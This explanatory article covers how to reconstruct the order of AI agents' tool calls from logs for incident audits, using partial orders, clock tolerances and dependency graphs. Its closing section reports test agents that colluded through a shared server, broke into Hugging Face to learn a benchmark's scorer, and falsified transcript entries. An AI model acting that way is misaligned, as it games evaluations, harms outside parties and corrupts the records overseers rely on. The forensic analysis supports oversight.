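# Recovering which steps ran in parallel from AI agents' tool-call logs: process discovery in incident audits

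## What a tool-call log records and what its order leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, for example to search files, run commands, query databases or send messages. The software around the model, called its harness, executes these calls, returns the results and usually logs them. When an agent does damage, such as deleting data that somebody still needed, the log is often the first evidence an auditor sees. The log is a list of calls, and a plain list cannot show which calls ran at the same time, because it has to put one above the other. Agents often run several tools at once, so a reader can wrongly conclude that a call higher in the list finished before the ones below it, or even caused them.

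Researchers in process mining, which reconstructs how work proceeds from the records of information systems, studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Their methods compare the records of many runs of the same task to infer which steps depend on each other and which can happen in any order. An auditor could use these methods to learn what an agent normally does, and then check where the run with the incident differed. How well this works depends first on what the log contains.

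### How an agent issues tool calls

The basic tool-calling cycle is much the same across vendors. OpenAI breaks it into five steps: the application sends the model a request with a list of available tools; the model replies with a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments; the application runs the corresponding code; it sends the output back in a second request; and the model either answers or makes more tool calls. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for speeding up coding agents, uses "turn" to mean one model response together with the calls it triggers and their results. A run is one execution of a task from start to end. Across 212 runs on a benchmark of very long coding tasks, the paper reports an average of 242 turns and 266 tool calls per run.

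What the model knows about the run sits in its context, the text it receives with each request. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, describes the context as append-only: every call and every result goes to the end, and the results already there are the sole basis for the next call. (Some harnesses depart from this in long runs. The one in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, replaces older messages with a summary when the context fills up.)

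A model can call several tools in a single turn. According to *Parallel tool use*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, developers may run these calls all at once, one after another, or in any mixture. The results then go back together in the next message, each with the identifier of its call. Harnesses differ in how they run the calls. Strands Agents, an agent toolkit, runs all the calls of a turn at once by default. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, runs them one at a time by default and warns that parallel execution can lead to race conditions, where the outcome depends on which step reaches shared data first. Anthropic's Agent SDK can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools that change something, such as file edits and shell commands, in sequence. The same pair of log entries can therefore record parallel calls under one harness and sequential calls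 under another, so an auditor needs the harness's settings as well as its log.

How often models call several tools at once varies widely. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gave several models the same harness and the same 423 program specifications. GPT-5.4 sent three library searches at once in 77% of the turns in which it searched, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent two in 82%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never made more than one call per turn. In the long coding runs that Yu and colleagues studied, fewer than 10% of turns contained two or more calls, and running those in parallel saved an average of 54 seconds in runs that spent 9,315 seconds inside tools. Calls from the same turn are therefore a small part of such runs, and steps can also overlap in other ways.

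### How parallel work becomes a single list

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) shows that calls from one turn can take effect in a different order from the one in the transcript. The experiment used LangGraph, a widely used agent framework whose standard component for running tools starts all of a turn's calls together, then collects the results in the order of the requests. Khan gave models a five-step job in which each step needs the one before: create a database, run its migrations, load reference data, build a search index, and switch on live traffic. In 33 turns, a model requested several of these steps at once. The transcript kept the order of the requests in all 33, but the steps took effect out of order in 24, and in some of those turns live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet.

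Khan simulated the tools' effects and delays and tested only one framework, so the results demonstrate a mechanism but give little evidence of how common it is. No reordering occurred when all the tools had equal delays. The results also depended on the model. Of the 33 turns, 30 came from GPT-4o mini and three from Llama 3.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time in all 60 of its turns.

Sub-agents also complicate the list. A sub-agent is a second instance of the model, with its own context, that handles part of the main agent's task. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, sub-agents run in the background by default. The call that starts one returns immediately with the status "async_launched", and the sub-agent's report arrives in a later turn. The harness stores the sub-agent's own tool calls in a separate file, and the sub-agent's messages carry the identifier of the call that launched it. Anthropic's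 coding agent can similarly run a shell command in the background without blocking the conversation. An auditor who pairs each request with its first result would conclude that these background jobs ended about when they began.

When a run spans several machines, someone has to merge their logs, usually by sorting on timestamps. Clocks on different machines can disagree by milliseconds, seconds or more, so the sorted list can place a reply before the request that prompted it. Coarse timestamps also produce ties, which the sorting program breaks by some other rule, such as the order in which it read the files.

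*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on disk. Its transcript has one record per line, each with an identifier and a reference to a parent record. Calls and results share an identifier, results carry a timestamp, and OpenClaw may add a duration for shell commands. Sub-agents have their own transcripts. OpenClaw also writes separate entries for the start and end of each tool call to a runtime log in a temporary directory, but its clean-up routine deletes log files older than 24 hours. An auditor who starts two days after an incident may therefore have the full transcript but not these entries, which are the best evidence of which calls overlapped.

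### Writing, clock time and influence

In an invented example used from here on, an agent must retire a database table. It lists the tables (L), backs up the one it will retire (B), verifies that nothing uses it (V), drops it, which deletes it from the database (D), and notifies the owner (N). B and V may run in either order or at the same time, but both must finish before D starts.

The *order of writing* is the order of the entries in the file. It depends on the harness's convention, which may be to log each step when it starts or when it ends. If B starts a second before V and finishes well after it, logging at the start puts B first and logging at the end puts V first, and both logs are correct.

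The *order in clock time* depends on when each step started and ended. If B ended before V began, B came first. If the two intervals overlap, neither step as a whole came first, and an auditor can see this only if the log records starts and ends separately rather than one timestamp per step. TomasuLLM deliberately lets the order in clock time differ from the order in which the model writes its calls. It drafts the calls that the model will probably make next, runs them early in isolated copies of the workspace, and releases each result only after the model has made that call and every earlier step has passed its checks. The visible sequence therefore follows the written order even when the calls ran in a different one.

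The *order of influence* describes which steps could have affected which others. One step can affect another through the agent's context, as when the model had already read the list of tables before it asked for the backup, or through the outside world, as when one call changes a file that another call reads. Position in the log doesn't reliably show either kind of influence. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), whose system *AgentTrails* turns agent logs into dependency graphs (graphs whose arrows lead from a step to the later steps that used its output), point out that neighbouring calls may be unrelated, while a later call may use something produced many steps earlier. In one case, Yu and colleagues traced what each of six consecutive calls read and wrote, and found that the longest chain of real dependences had only four calls.

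Calls from the same turn can still affect each other through changes they make outside the model's context. In Anthropic's walk-through of its agent loop, for example, Claude edits a source file and re-runs the tests in one turn, and the tests depend on the edit. But neither call's result can have influenced the other request, because the model wrote both requests before it saw either result.

### Partial orders and happened-before

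A *total order* puts every step before or after every other step, while a *partial order* can leave some pairs unordered. A trace is the record of a single run. *Inductive Process Discovery from Partially Ordered Event Data* (Kourani, Breuer and colleagues, 2026) defines a partially ordered trace as a triple (*E*, ≺, *λ*), where *E* is a finite set of events, ≺ means "precedes", and *λ* gives each event the name of its activity. No event precedes itself, and if *e* ≺ *f* and *f* ≺ *g*, then *e* ≺ *g*. Two different events are incomparable if neither precedes the other.

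For the table job the rule gives L ≺ B, L ≺ V, B ≺ D, V ≺ D and D ≺ N, plus whatever follows from these, such as L ≺ N. B and V are incomparable. A *linearisation* is a single list that contains every step once and respects ≺, and here there are exactly two:

- L B V D N
- L V B D N

A set of *k* mutually incomparable steps has *k*! linearisations, so five such steps allow 120 lists and ten allow more than 3.6 million. A log that stores one list per run doesn't record that the other lists were possible. Nobody can recover that information from the list alone, because L B V D N is also a linearisation of a strict chain in which B had to come before V.

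Kourani and colleagues note that incomparable events may stand for real concurrency or only for uncertainty. An auditor needs to distinguish the two, so it helps to have separate terms. Two steps are *overlapping* if they were running at the same time. They are *independent* if neither used the other's effects or changed because of them. Their *order is unknown* if the evidence does not settle the sequence. Overlap and independence do not imply each other. A backup and a deletion that work on the same table at the same moment overlap and interfere, while B and V could run an hour apart and still be independent. "Order unknown" describes the evidence rather than the run, so a server log found later may change it.

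The classic account of the order of influence comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1978 defined a relation called *happened-before* for systems whose parts communicate by messages. It applies to instantaneous events, so a tool call contributes at least two, its start and its end. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in these cases:

- *a* and *b* belong to the same process and *a* came first;
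- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt;
- there is an event *c* with *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

No clock appears in this definition, which is why it survives clocks that disagree. If *a* → *b*, then *a* could have influenced *b*; it need not have done so. If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, neither could have influenced the other, provided that the auditor has counted every channel. Leave out a shared file, and two steps may look unconnected although one overwrote the other's data. (Lamport called such unconnected events "concurrent". Process mining uses that word differently.)

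### Process mining and the ten earlier runs

Process mining began in the late 1990s, when researchers working on workflow systems, the software that routes orders or insurance claims through an office, started to derive models of the work from the records those systems kept. In *Foundations of Process Discovery*, Wil van der Aalst assumes that each event has a case (one order, one claim), an activity and a timestamp. Sorting a case's events by time gives a trace, and an *event log* is a collection of traces in which the same trace can occur many times. For agents, the case is a run and the activity is the name of a step. *Process discovery* is building a model of the process from the event log, and *conformance checking* is comparing a trace with a model or a rule to find where they disagree. Two activities are *concurrent* in such a model if they can happen in either order or at the same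 time, which doesn't establish what two particular steps did on a particular day.

Suppose the agent has retired tables ten times before, without trouble, and the harness logged each run by start time:

| Trace | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| L B V D N | 6 |
| L V B D N | 4 |

Both orders of B and V occur, and D always comes after both. A discovery algorithm can work from this kind of pattern.

### The incident run

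The eleventh run goes wrong. Its log, again by start time, has L B V D N. The table is gone and the backup turns out to be incomplete. Later, investigators find server records with the actual times, in seconds from the start of the run:

| Step | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| L, list tables | 0 | 1 |
| B, back up | 2 | 41 |
| V, verify that nothing uses the table | 3 | 5 |
| D, drop the table | 9 | 10 |
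| N, notify the owner | 12 | 13 |

The backup was still running when the agent dropped the table, and it ended 31 seconds after the drop finished. The rule allows B to overlap with V but not with D, and in this run it overlapped with both. Yet the faulty run has the same log as the most common good run. The earlier runs were good because the backup ended before the drop began, but a log ordered by start time does not show whether this happened in any of the eleven runs.

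Listing the incident run by end time would have given L V D N B and made the fault obvious. The intervals give only a partial order, in which L precedes everything, V precedes D, D precedes N, and B is incomparable with V, D and N. It has four linearisations, L B V D N, L V B D N, L V D B N and L V D N B. The first two are the only lists the rule permits.

Times like these can arise without an unusual failure. If the harness launched the backup as a background job, the model would have received a notice within a second or so that the job had started, then a clean result from V. It could then have called D with nothing in its context to suggest that B was unfinished. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the general problem as a split between a response channel, which is what the agent sees, and an effect channel, which is what happened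 on the server. The harness's log belongs to the response channel, while the 41 seconds came from the server.

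## Establishing the order of steps within one incident run

To order the steps of a single run, an auditor can start by labeling every pair "order unknown" and change the label to "*a* came before *b*" only where evidence supports it. The auditor can then order more pairs by transitivity. For example, if L came before V and V came before D, then L came before D. If these relations form a loop, at least one piece of evidence is wrong. The remaining pairs stay "order unknown".

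It makes sense to start with the evidence that needs the fewest assumptions. Identifiers and turns need no clock, timestamps need clocks accurate to within a known margin, and matching values between calls needs a judgement about where each value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, similarly grades the links in an agent's record by origin. A link is instrumented if the harness emitted it, inferred if a model or a person assigned it afterwards, and declared if the agent reported it. Declared links are the weakest, so an agent's statement that it waited for the backup belongs at the bottom of the ranking. The survey does not count one step merely following another in time as a link.

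All of this assumes that nobody has altered the record. Wang and colleagues tabulated descriptions of observability and provenance systems, and none of those descriptions mentioned signing or any other protection that would reveal tampering.

### Identifiers and turns

To find out which identifiers OpenClaw leaves behind, Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time and saved an image of the disk after each. They compared consecutive images to see which files each action had changed, and read the source code to interpret those files. A call and its result share an identifier, which is named `id` in the call and `toolCallId` in the result. The runtime log's entries for the start and end of a call, if they still exist, carry the same `toolCallId`, so an auditor can match the log to the transcript call by call. If a call appears in the runtime log but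 not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript.

Pairing a request with its result proves only that the request came before the result. The auditor still needs the pairing to tell which result belongs to which request when several calls to the same tool are open at once. The parent references between transcript records prove even less about the order of the steps, since they give only the order in which OpenClaw wrote the records.

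Turns are more informative. In the basic tool-calling cycle, the model writes its next requests only after the harness has returned the results of the previous turn. Every call in one turn therefore returned something before the harness received any request from the next. In Lamport's terms, the results are a message from the harness to the model, and the next requests are a message back. The conclusion holds however wrong the clocks are. (Harnesses that start likely calls before the model asks for them, as TomasuLLM does, are an exception, because the work can begin before the request.)

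The same scheme covers sub-agents. OpenClaw starts a sub-agent with a call to `sessions_spawn`, which records the identifier of the sub-agent's session, and the session index may list the parent in a field called `spawnedBy`. All the sub-agent's steps come after the spawning call. They come before anything the main agent requested after it received the sub-agent's final report, unless the sub-agent left a job running. The identifiers do not order the sub-agent's steps against the main agent's steps between the spawning call and the receipt of that report.

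The registry in `subagents/runs.json` records when each sub-agent started and ended, but Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw may delete an entry as soon as the sub-agent finishes, or after a deadline that defaults to 60 minutes after creation. The sub-agent's transcript often survives on disk. It lists the task under the role "user", although the main agent wrote it, so an auditor who overlooks the parent link could attribute the instruction to a person. The study covers one version of software that was changing quickly, so an auditor should check the fields against the version that ran.

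Within a turn, the identifiers don't show the order of the calls. None of the calls can have used another's result, but they may still have collided in a shared file or database. To find possible collisions, the auditor lists what each call read and wrote, then looks for pairs in which both calls accessed the same resource and at least one changed it. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly describes parallel reads as relatively safe and parallel writes as a source of race conditions.

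Version numbers can expose some collisions without any clock. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating agents that share data, defines a structural race condition as one in which two agents read the same version *v* of an item and both commit changes against *v*, without rereading the item after the first commit. The second commit can then silently overwrite the first. If the data store logs the version each write started from, the auditor can search for two accepted writes that started from the same version of the same item.

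Collisions are common enough to justify searching for them. *CoAgent* cites an audit of more than 200 multi-agent traces that attributes over a third of all failures to misalignment between agents. That category includes agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other, along with other kinds of misalignment.

Suppose the table job's transcript has four turns: L alone, then B and V together, then D, then N. From the turns, L came before B and V, V before D, and D before N. B also seems to have come before D, because the harness returned a result for B before the model requested D. Whether it did depends on what that result contained.

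### Jobs that return before their work is done

A result normally means that the tool has finished, but shell commands are a frequent exception. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Background exec and process tool*, a command still running after 10 seconds returns by default with the status "running", a session identifier and a short piece of its output. The agent can also request a background job, which returns at once. A command can also exit while a process it launched is still running. OpenClaw tracks most such processes, but on macOS it cannot detect those that leave the command's process group.

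It helps to split such a call into three events: the request, the return and the completion of the work. The request comes first, but the return and the completion can be far apart in time. Only the backup's completion matters for the rule that the backup must finish before the drop starts.

The best evidence in the transcript that the work finished is a later notice, which in OpenClaw includes the exit code, the duration and the last 2,000 characters of output. Anything the agent requested after reading the notice must have started after the work ended. The notice's position in the transcript gives only the latest time the work could have ended, because OpenClaw holds notices back while the session is busy and may deliver several in one message. A missing notice proves little, since users can switch notices off.

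When OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, restarts, ordinary background commands normally stop too, and the agent gets a notice about each lost command whose exit would have woken the conversation. After some crashes, however, OpenClaw can report only that the command may still be running. Cancelling a job leaves similar uncertainty, because a successful `process kill` confirms only that OpenClaw accepted the request, and the exit itself has to be checked later.

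Suppose the result for B, the backup, has the status "running", and no notice of its completion arrived before the model requested D, the table drop. The auditor must then remove the arrow from B to D. The order of the two is unknown on this evidence alone, because the backup might have finished unannounced in the seconds before the drop. But the transcript already shows that the agent requested the drop without confirmation that the backup was complete.

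The times can also help identify how the harness launched the backup. If OpenClaw had used its default 10-second wait, B would have returned at second 12. The model receives the results of B and V together, so it could not have requested D until then, but D started at second 9. An explicit background launch fits the times, and the call's arguments should show whether the agent asked for one.

### Start and finish times

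With a start and a finish for every step, the auditor can apply an interval rule. Kourani, Park and van der Aalst (2025), in *Revealing Inherent Concurrency in Event Data*, define it for a step *i* that starts at *s*ᵢ and ends at *e*ᵢ:

*i* ≺ *j* if and only if *e*ᵢ < *s*ⱼ

Step *i* precedes step *j*, written *i* ≺ *j*, if and only if *i*'s end time *e*ᵢ is earlier than *j*'s start time *s*ⱼ. This relation is always a partial order. No step precedes itself, because no step ends before it starts. And if *i* ≺ *j* and *j* ≺ *k*, then *e*ᵢ < *s*ⱼ ≤ *e*ⱼ < *s*ₖ, so *i* ≺ *k*.

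For the incident run, the rule gives the partial order described earlier, in which B is unordered with V, D and N. The server's times show that B and D overlapped, which could not be determined from the transcript, so the auditor can replace "order unknown" with "overlapping".

The rule depends on accurate times, and a single timestamp on a result may not record when the tool finished. According to the source code in *exec.rs*, clark_agent, a small open-source harness, runs the calls of a turn concurrently by default, then finalises them one by one in the order the model wrote them. A fast call listed after a slow one has to wait, so a timestamp taken at that last stage would be too late. Separate events for the start and end of each tool are better. In the concurrent mode that Strands Agents' *ToolExecutorStrategy* describes, each tool's events stay in order but can interleave with those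 of other tools, so the auditor again has to pair them by identifier.

Late recording has the same effect on a larger scale. Kourani, Park and van der Aalst give the example of a nurse who takes a blood sample in the afternoon but logs it at the end of the shift. The hospital records an X-ray that evening with only a date, which the computer reads as midnight. Sorting by these times would wrongly put the X-ray first. They propose rounding all times to the day, which loses the order of events within a day but avoids introducing a false one.

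Missing times are more dangerous because the error can be invisible. When their method finds no matching start for a finish, or when the log has no separate starts and finishes, it treats the step as a single instant. This is a reasonable shortcut for learning from thousands of cases. In an audit of one run, it can reverse the finding:

- If the log gives B only the time 2, the rule places B before V, D and N, and the run looks correct.
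- If the log gives B only the time 41, the rule places B after N, as if the agent had started the backup once the table was gone.

When a step's finish time is unknown, an auditor should instead assume that the step could have finished at any time from its start onwards. B then stays unordered relative to V, D and N until better evidence is found.

Matching each start to its finish can also go wrong. Kourani, Park and van der Aalst match them first in, first out, so the earliest start of an activity is paired with its earliest finish. Suppose an agent backs up a large table from second 0 to second 40 and a small one from second 5 to second 10. First-in-first-out pairing gives the large backup the interval from 0 to 10 and the small one the interval from 5 to 40. If the agent dropped the large table at second 12, the drop would look safe even though the backup still had 28 seconds to run.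 Call identifiers prevent this mistake, which is one reason to establish them first.

### Clock error

Timestamps from different machines need a margin. Kourani and colleagues, in their paper on discovery from partially ordered data, use a tolerance Δ. Event *e* with timestamp *τ*(*e*) precedes event *f* only if

*τ*(*e*) + Δ < *τ*(*f*)

This also yields a partial order. Since Δ is zero or more, no event precedes itself. If *e* ≺ *f* and *f* ≺ *g*, then *τ*(*e*) + Δ < *τ*(*f*) ≤ *τ*(*f*) + Δ < *τ*(*g*), so *e* ≺ *g*. Being unordered, however, is not transitive. With Δ = 4 and events at seconds 0, 3 and 6, the first two are unordered and the last two are unordered, but the first precedes the last. An auditor therefore cannot sort events into groups that happened "at about the same time" and order only the groups.

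The required Δ depends on the clocks. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how intrusion detectors use time, state that two timestamps guarantee an order if they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' maximum errors, including rounding. For steps with a duration, the auditor can widen each interval at both ends by its clock's maximum error and apply the interval rule to the widened intervals. The result is still a partial order because the widened steps are also intervals.

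These clock errors can be large. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Today's servers may well be more accurate, but an auditor should measure the error where possible by comparing each log with events whose time is known from another source. Two steps timed by the same machine are easier to order. A fixed error shifts both equally and so doesn't change their order, provided that the clock never ran backwards and the auditor treats equal timestamps as unordered.

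Heinzl and Nissl also distinguish the time a sensor assigns to an event from the time its record reaches the log collector. Transmission delays affect only the arrival time, and they can be much longer than the clock error. A log sorted by arrival time may therefore be out of order even if every clock was perfect. Consistent times also do not prove that a record is genuine, because someone who forges a whole sequence can keep its times consistent.

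The margin that an audit can tolerate differs from finding to finding. If every step in the incident run had taken place on a different machine, the times alone would support these conclusions:

| Finding | Times compared (s) | Holds if the combined clock error is below |
|---|---|---|
| L finished before B started | 1 and 2 | 1 s |
| L finished before V started | 1 and 3 | 2 s |
| V finished before D started | 5 and 9 | 4 s |
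| D finished before N started | 10 and 12 | 2 s |
| B was unfinished when D started | 9 and 41 | 32 s |

If two clocks may each be 10 seconds off, their combined error can reach 20 seconds. The timestamps then no longer establish any of the first four findings, though the turns still do. The timestamps still establish the fifth finding, the decisive one, by a margin of 12 seconds. An auditor can therefore often report the decisive finding with confidence even when the timestamps leave most of the run unordered.

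The tolerance rule leaves steps unordered both when they really overlapped and when their times are too close to call, so an auditor has to label the two cases separately by hand. Timestamps prove that two steps overlapped only if each started before the other finished by more than the margin. B started at 2 seconds and D finished at 10, while D started at 9 and B finished at 41, so the timestamps alone prove an overlap only if the combined error is below 8 seconds. If the error is larger, the transcript has to show that B started before D finished. It does, because the status "running" came back before the model requested D.

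### Data reuse

A step that uses another step's output must have come after that output appeared. If a call contains a random identifier that an earlier call returned, and the agent could not have got it anywhere else, the order is as certain as the log. In practice the origin of a value is often less clear, so this evidence ranks below identifiers, turns and timestamps.

AgentTrails, the system by Wu and colleagues, builds its dependency graph from such matches, working from the raw log without any changes to the harness. It first turns each tool call into a node and gives separate nodes to the things the call returned, such as files, records or values. From the response it extracts the keys of each returned thing, the strings that identify it: a storage identifier, a filename, a web address. It then searches the arguments of later calls for those keys. Writing *K*(*e*ⱼ) for the keys of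 an output *e*ⱼ from call *j*, and refs(*c*ᵢ) for everything that the arguments of call *i* refer to, it draws an arrow from the output to call *i* if

*K*(*e*ⱼ) ∩ refs(*c*ᵢ) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*

In words, the two sets share at least one key, and call *j* stands earlier in the log than call *i*.

These exact matches form the core of the graph. AgentTrails also collects weaker signs of a connection, such as a search term, column name or other value that appears in an earlier response and a later argument, and stores them as candidates without asserting them as links. A language model then receives the draft graph with the candidates and proposes edits. The system accepts an edit only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of the log and fits the graph's format. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits remain distinguishable in the result, so an auditor can rely on the exact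 links and review the rest by hand.

In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues loaded the trace of an agent that had calculated a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log listed the steps in sequence, but the graph showed which steps used the results of others. Several independent quantities were used to calculate one constant, two separate energy calculations used that constant, and the final answer used both energies. Neither energy calculation used the other's output, so their order in the log didn't reflect a flow of data between them.

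The evaluation has not got far. Wu and colleagues annotated 10 traces by hand, marking 234 dependencies as an answer key. They call the preliminary results promising and describe a full evaluation as under way, but they give no figures for how many of the 234 the system found or how many false links it added. They have not yet tested it on very long traces either. (Other researchers have built graphs to locate the step that caused a failure, and their experiments come up later.)

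*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses dependency links to compare the tool use of 18 models on simulated customer-service tasks. Plain string matching produced too many false links, because dates and common identifiers recur by coincidence. The paper's method therefore discards values shorter than three characters and a list of uninformative words, then asks a language model whether the value first became available through the earlier call. People who checked 50 of the links that the model had accepted agreed with 96% of them. Most of the errors involved values that could have come either from the user or from an earlier result. The agreement is encouraging, but the check did not measure how many real links the method missed.

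The table job has this ambiguity. If the user named the table in the original request, its name also appears in the output of L and in the arguments of B, V and D. An exact match would link L to all three, although the agent knew the name before it listed anything. The order of turns still shows that L ran first, but the shared name adds no evidence that L influenced the later steps. Even when a match is genuine, Wang and colleagues point out that reading a log is not enough to show that a step would have gone differently without some input. That requires replaying the run, removing the input or tracking the flow of information.

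The matching rule cannot detect side effects that never appear in a call's arguments. The call that drops the table (D) needs only the table's name. It contains no key from the backup (B) and nothing from V's answer that the table is unused, so exact matching draws no arrow from B or V to D. The graph therefore lacks the one dependency whose violation caused the damage. An auditor who took missing arrows as proof of independence would conclude that the backup and the drop could safely run in any order. The weaker candidates might link B to D through the table's name, but they would link any two calls that mention the table.

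Background jobs cause a subtler version of this problem. Suppose the launch notice for B included the path of the future backup file, and the agent sent this path to the owner in N. The rule correctly links B to N, since the notice came before the message. But the path existed long before the file was complete, and the backup continued for 28 seconds after N ended.

The other limit is the condition *j* < *i*. AgentTrails assumes the log is in the right order and excludes links that would run backwards, which also keeps the graph free of loops. Its arrows therefore always agree with the log, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the log's order. If someone merged logs from two machines and a clock error put a call above the one that supplied its input, the rule would drop the real link without warning. An auditor can check for this by running the match in both directions. If a distinctive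 value appears in a call's arguments before it appears in any response, either it came from another source, such as the user or the model itself, or the log is in the wrong order.

A match between two calls in the same turn does not show that information passed through the agent's context. If one call creates a file and the next reads it, the filename may appear in both the first call's result and the second call's arguments, but the model chose the name before it saw any result. The match does identify a file that both calls touched, where they may have collided.

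### The order of the incident run

L came first, followed by V, D and N in that order. B started after L and overlapped all three. The turns establish the order from L to N without any clock, and the status "running" removes the false arrow from B to D. The server's times show that the backup (B) was still running when the drop (D) began, and this would still hold with a clock error of just under 32 seconds.

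The order alone does not prove that the drop damaged the backup. The backup might have copied the whole table before second 9 and spent the remaining 32 seconds compressing the file, in which case something else made the backup incomplete. To find out, the auditor needs evidence from the backup itself, such as an error at second 9 or 10, or the last row it copied.

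## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: ordering the acts of about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a given vulnerability. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July they began leaving messages on a shared server from which they could install software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board by the end of 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. OpenAI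 noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI working with two sets of records. These were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the reasoning and actions of a single agent run. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators could therefore see the order of one agent's actions, but not how they interleaved with those of other agents.

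### Estimating when each action happened

Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that prints the date or received a web response with a fresh timestamp. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent write a program to collect these times. The program accepted a time only if it came from a suitable call and its result, because transcripts can also contain old dates. It also discarded times that conflicted with the transcript's start, end or order.

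Between two known times, the method spreads the transcript's entries evenly. If an agent saw the time *t*₀ at entry *m*₀ and *t*₁ at entry *m*₁, an entry *m* between them gets the time

*t*(*m*) = *t*₀ + (*t*₁ − *t*₀) × (*m* − *m*₀) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Suppose an agent saw 10:00:00 at entry 100 and 10:10:00 at entry 120. The formula counts each step from one entry to the next as 30 seconds, so it gives entry 105 the time 10:02:30. But if the command in entry 101 ran for eight minutes and the other steps shared the remaining two equally, the true time of entry 105 was about 10:08:25, and the estimate is almost six minutes too early. This error can't change the order of one agent's entries, because the formula always gives the later entry the later time, but it can put entries from different agents in the wrong order.

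The method extended the line before the first known time and after the last if at least four nearby known times fit it well. Otherwise, it used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

To test the estimates, Wijk and colleagues hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and the 90th percentile was about a minute. The error was within five minutes in 99.8% of the tests and larger in the other 280 or so. The largest error was about nine hours, and the fifth largest was about 20 minutes.

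These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tend to cluster, and the test used only those with others close by on both sides, so it provides little evidence of accuracy in long stretches without a known time or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues warn that some estimates in those places may be hours off.

OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions: ten where the agent had seen the time, and ten that fell between such actions and whose times had been estimated. The times the agents had seen were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes. The check was independent of the method's own data, but it was small. Even if a quarter of all estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

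### Tracing messages to their writers and readers

An auditor can use messages to order the acts of two agents without a clock. If agent B read a message that agent A posted, then everything A did before posting it happened before everything B did after reading it, in Lamport's sense of "happened before".

To find out how many messages they could trace, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 at random from 7 to 13 July, excluding files. An analysis agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each one. It found the exact call for 93. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The agent found only a likely source for six more messages and nothing for the last one. The paper's itemised list gives seven messages with only a likely source, not six, but this small slip doesn't affect the result.

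Three of the messages appeared about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their likely author's transcript had ended. The last came from a background process that posted a message whenever a certain file-archiving program ran. The search found the call that had started this process many hours earlier. An auditor who gave the message the time of that call would put it far too early, as with the background backup in the table job. The late message also suggests that the transcript may be incomplete. The process was still running, so the agent's container (the isolated environment in which its commands ran) was running too. Wijk and colleagues think the agent was probably still running as well and that the end of its transcript is missing, but the container may have kept running after the agent stopped.

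Two other messages came from a single agent whose container had been reset. Resets erased recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but its posts stayed on the board. This agent later found its own messages and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. An agent's earlier steps can usually be assumed to inform its later ones. After a reset, the erased steps still came first in clock time, but they could influence later steps only through what they left behind, such as posts and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents had found the board.

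A failed search is weak evidence that an agent did not write a message. In an earlier round, with only about 285 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues tried to identify the agents that wrote 15 messages about the attack and found three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. The investigators refined their search before the final round, but they had no complete record of which agent wrote each message to test it against.

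The name on a message does not prove which agent posted it. On 13 July an agent admitted on the board that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and triggered something as a result. A tool call in a transcript is better evidence of authorship, but agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. Only tamper-evident logs, discussed later, would rule out further falsification.

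To trace readers as well, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in portions, pick out up to five important posts and ten important readings in each portion, and match the readings to the posts. The resulting database has about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the agents sent. Some are duplicates, but more are probably posts that never went through, for instance because they were too long. A failed post cannot have influenced other agents, so an auditor should check that the post reached the board before relying on a match.

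The tracing relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes. Analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. They checked what they could by hand, but there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days.

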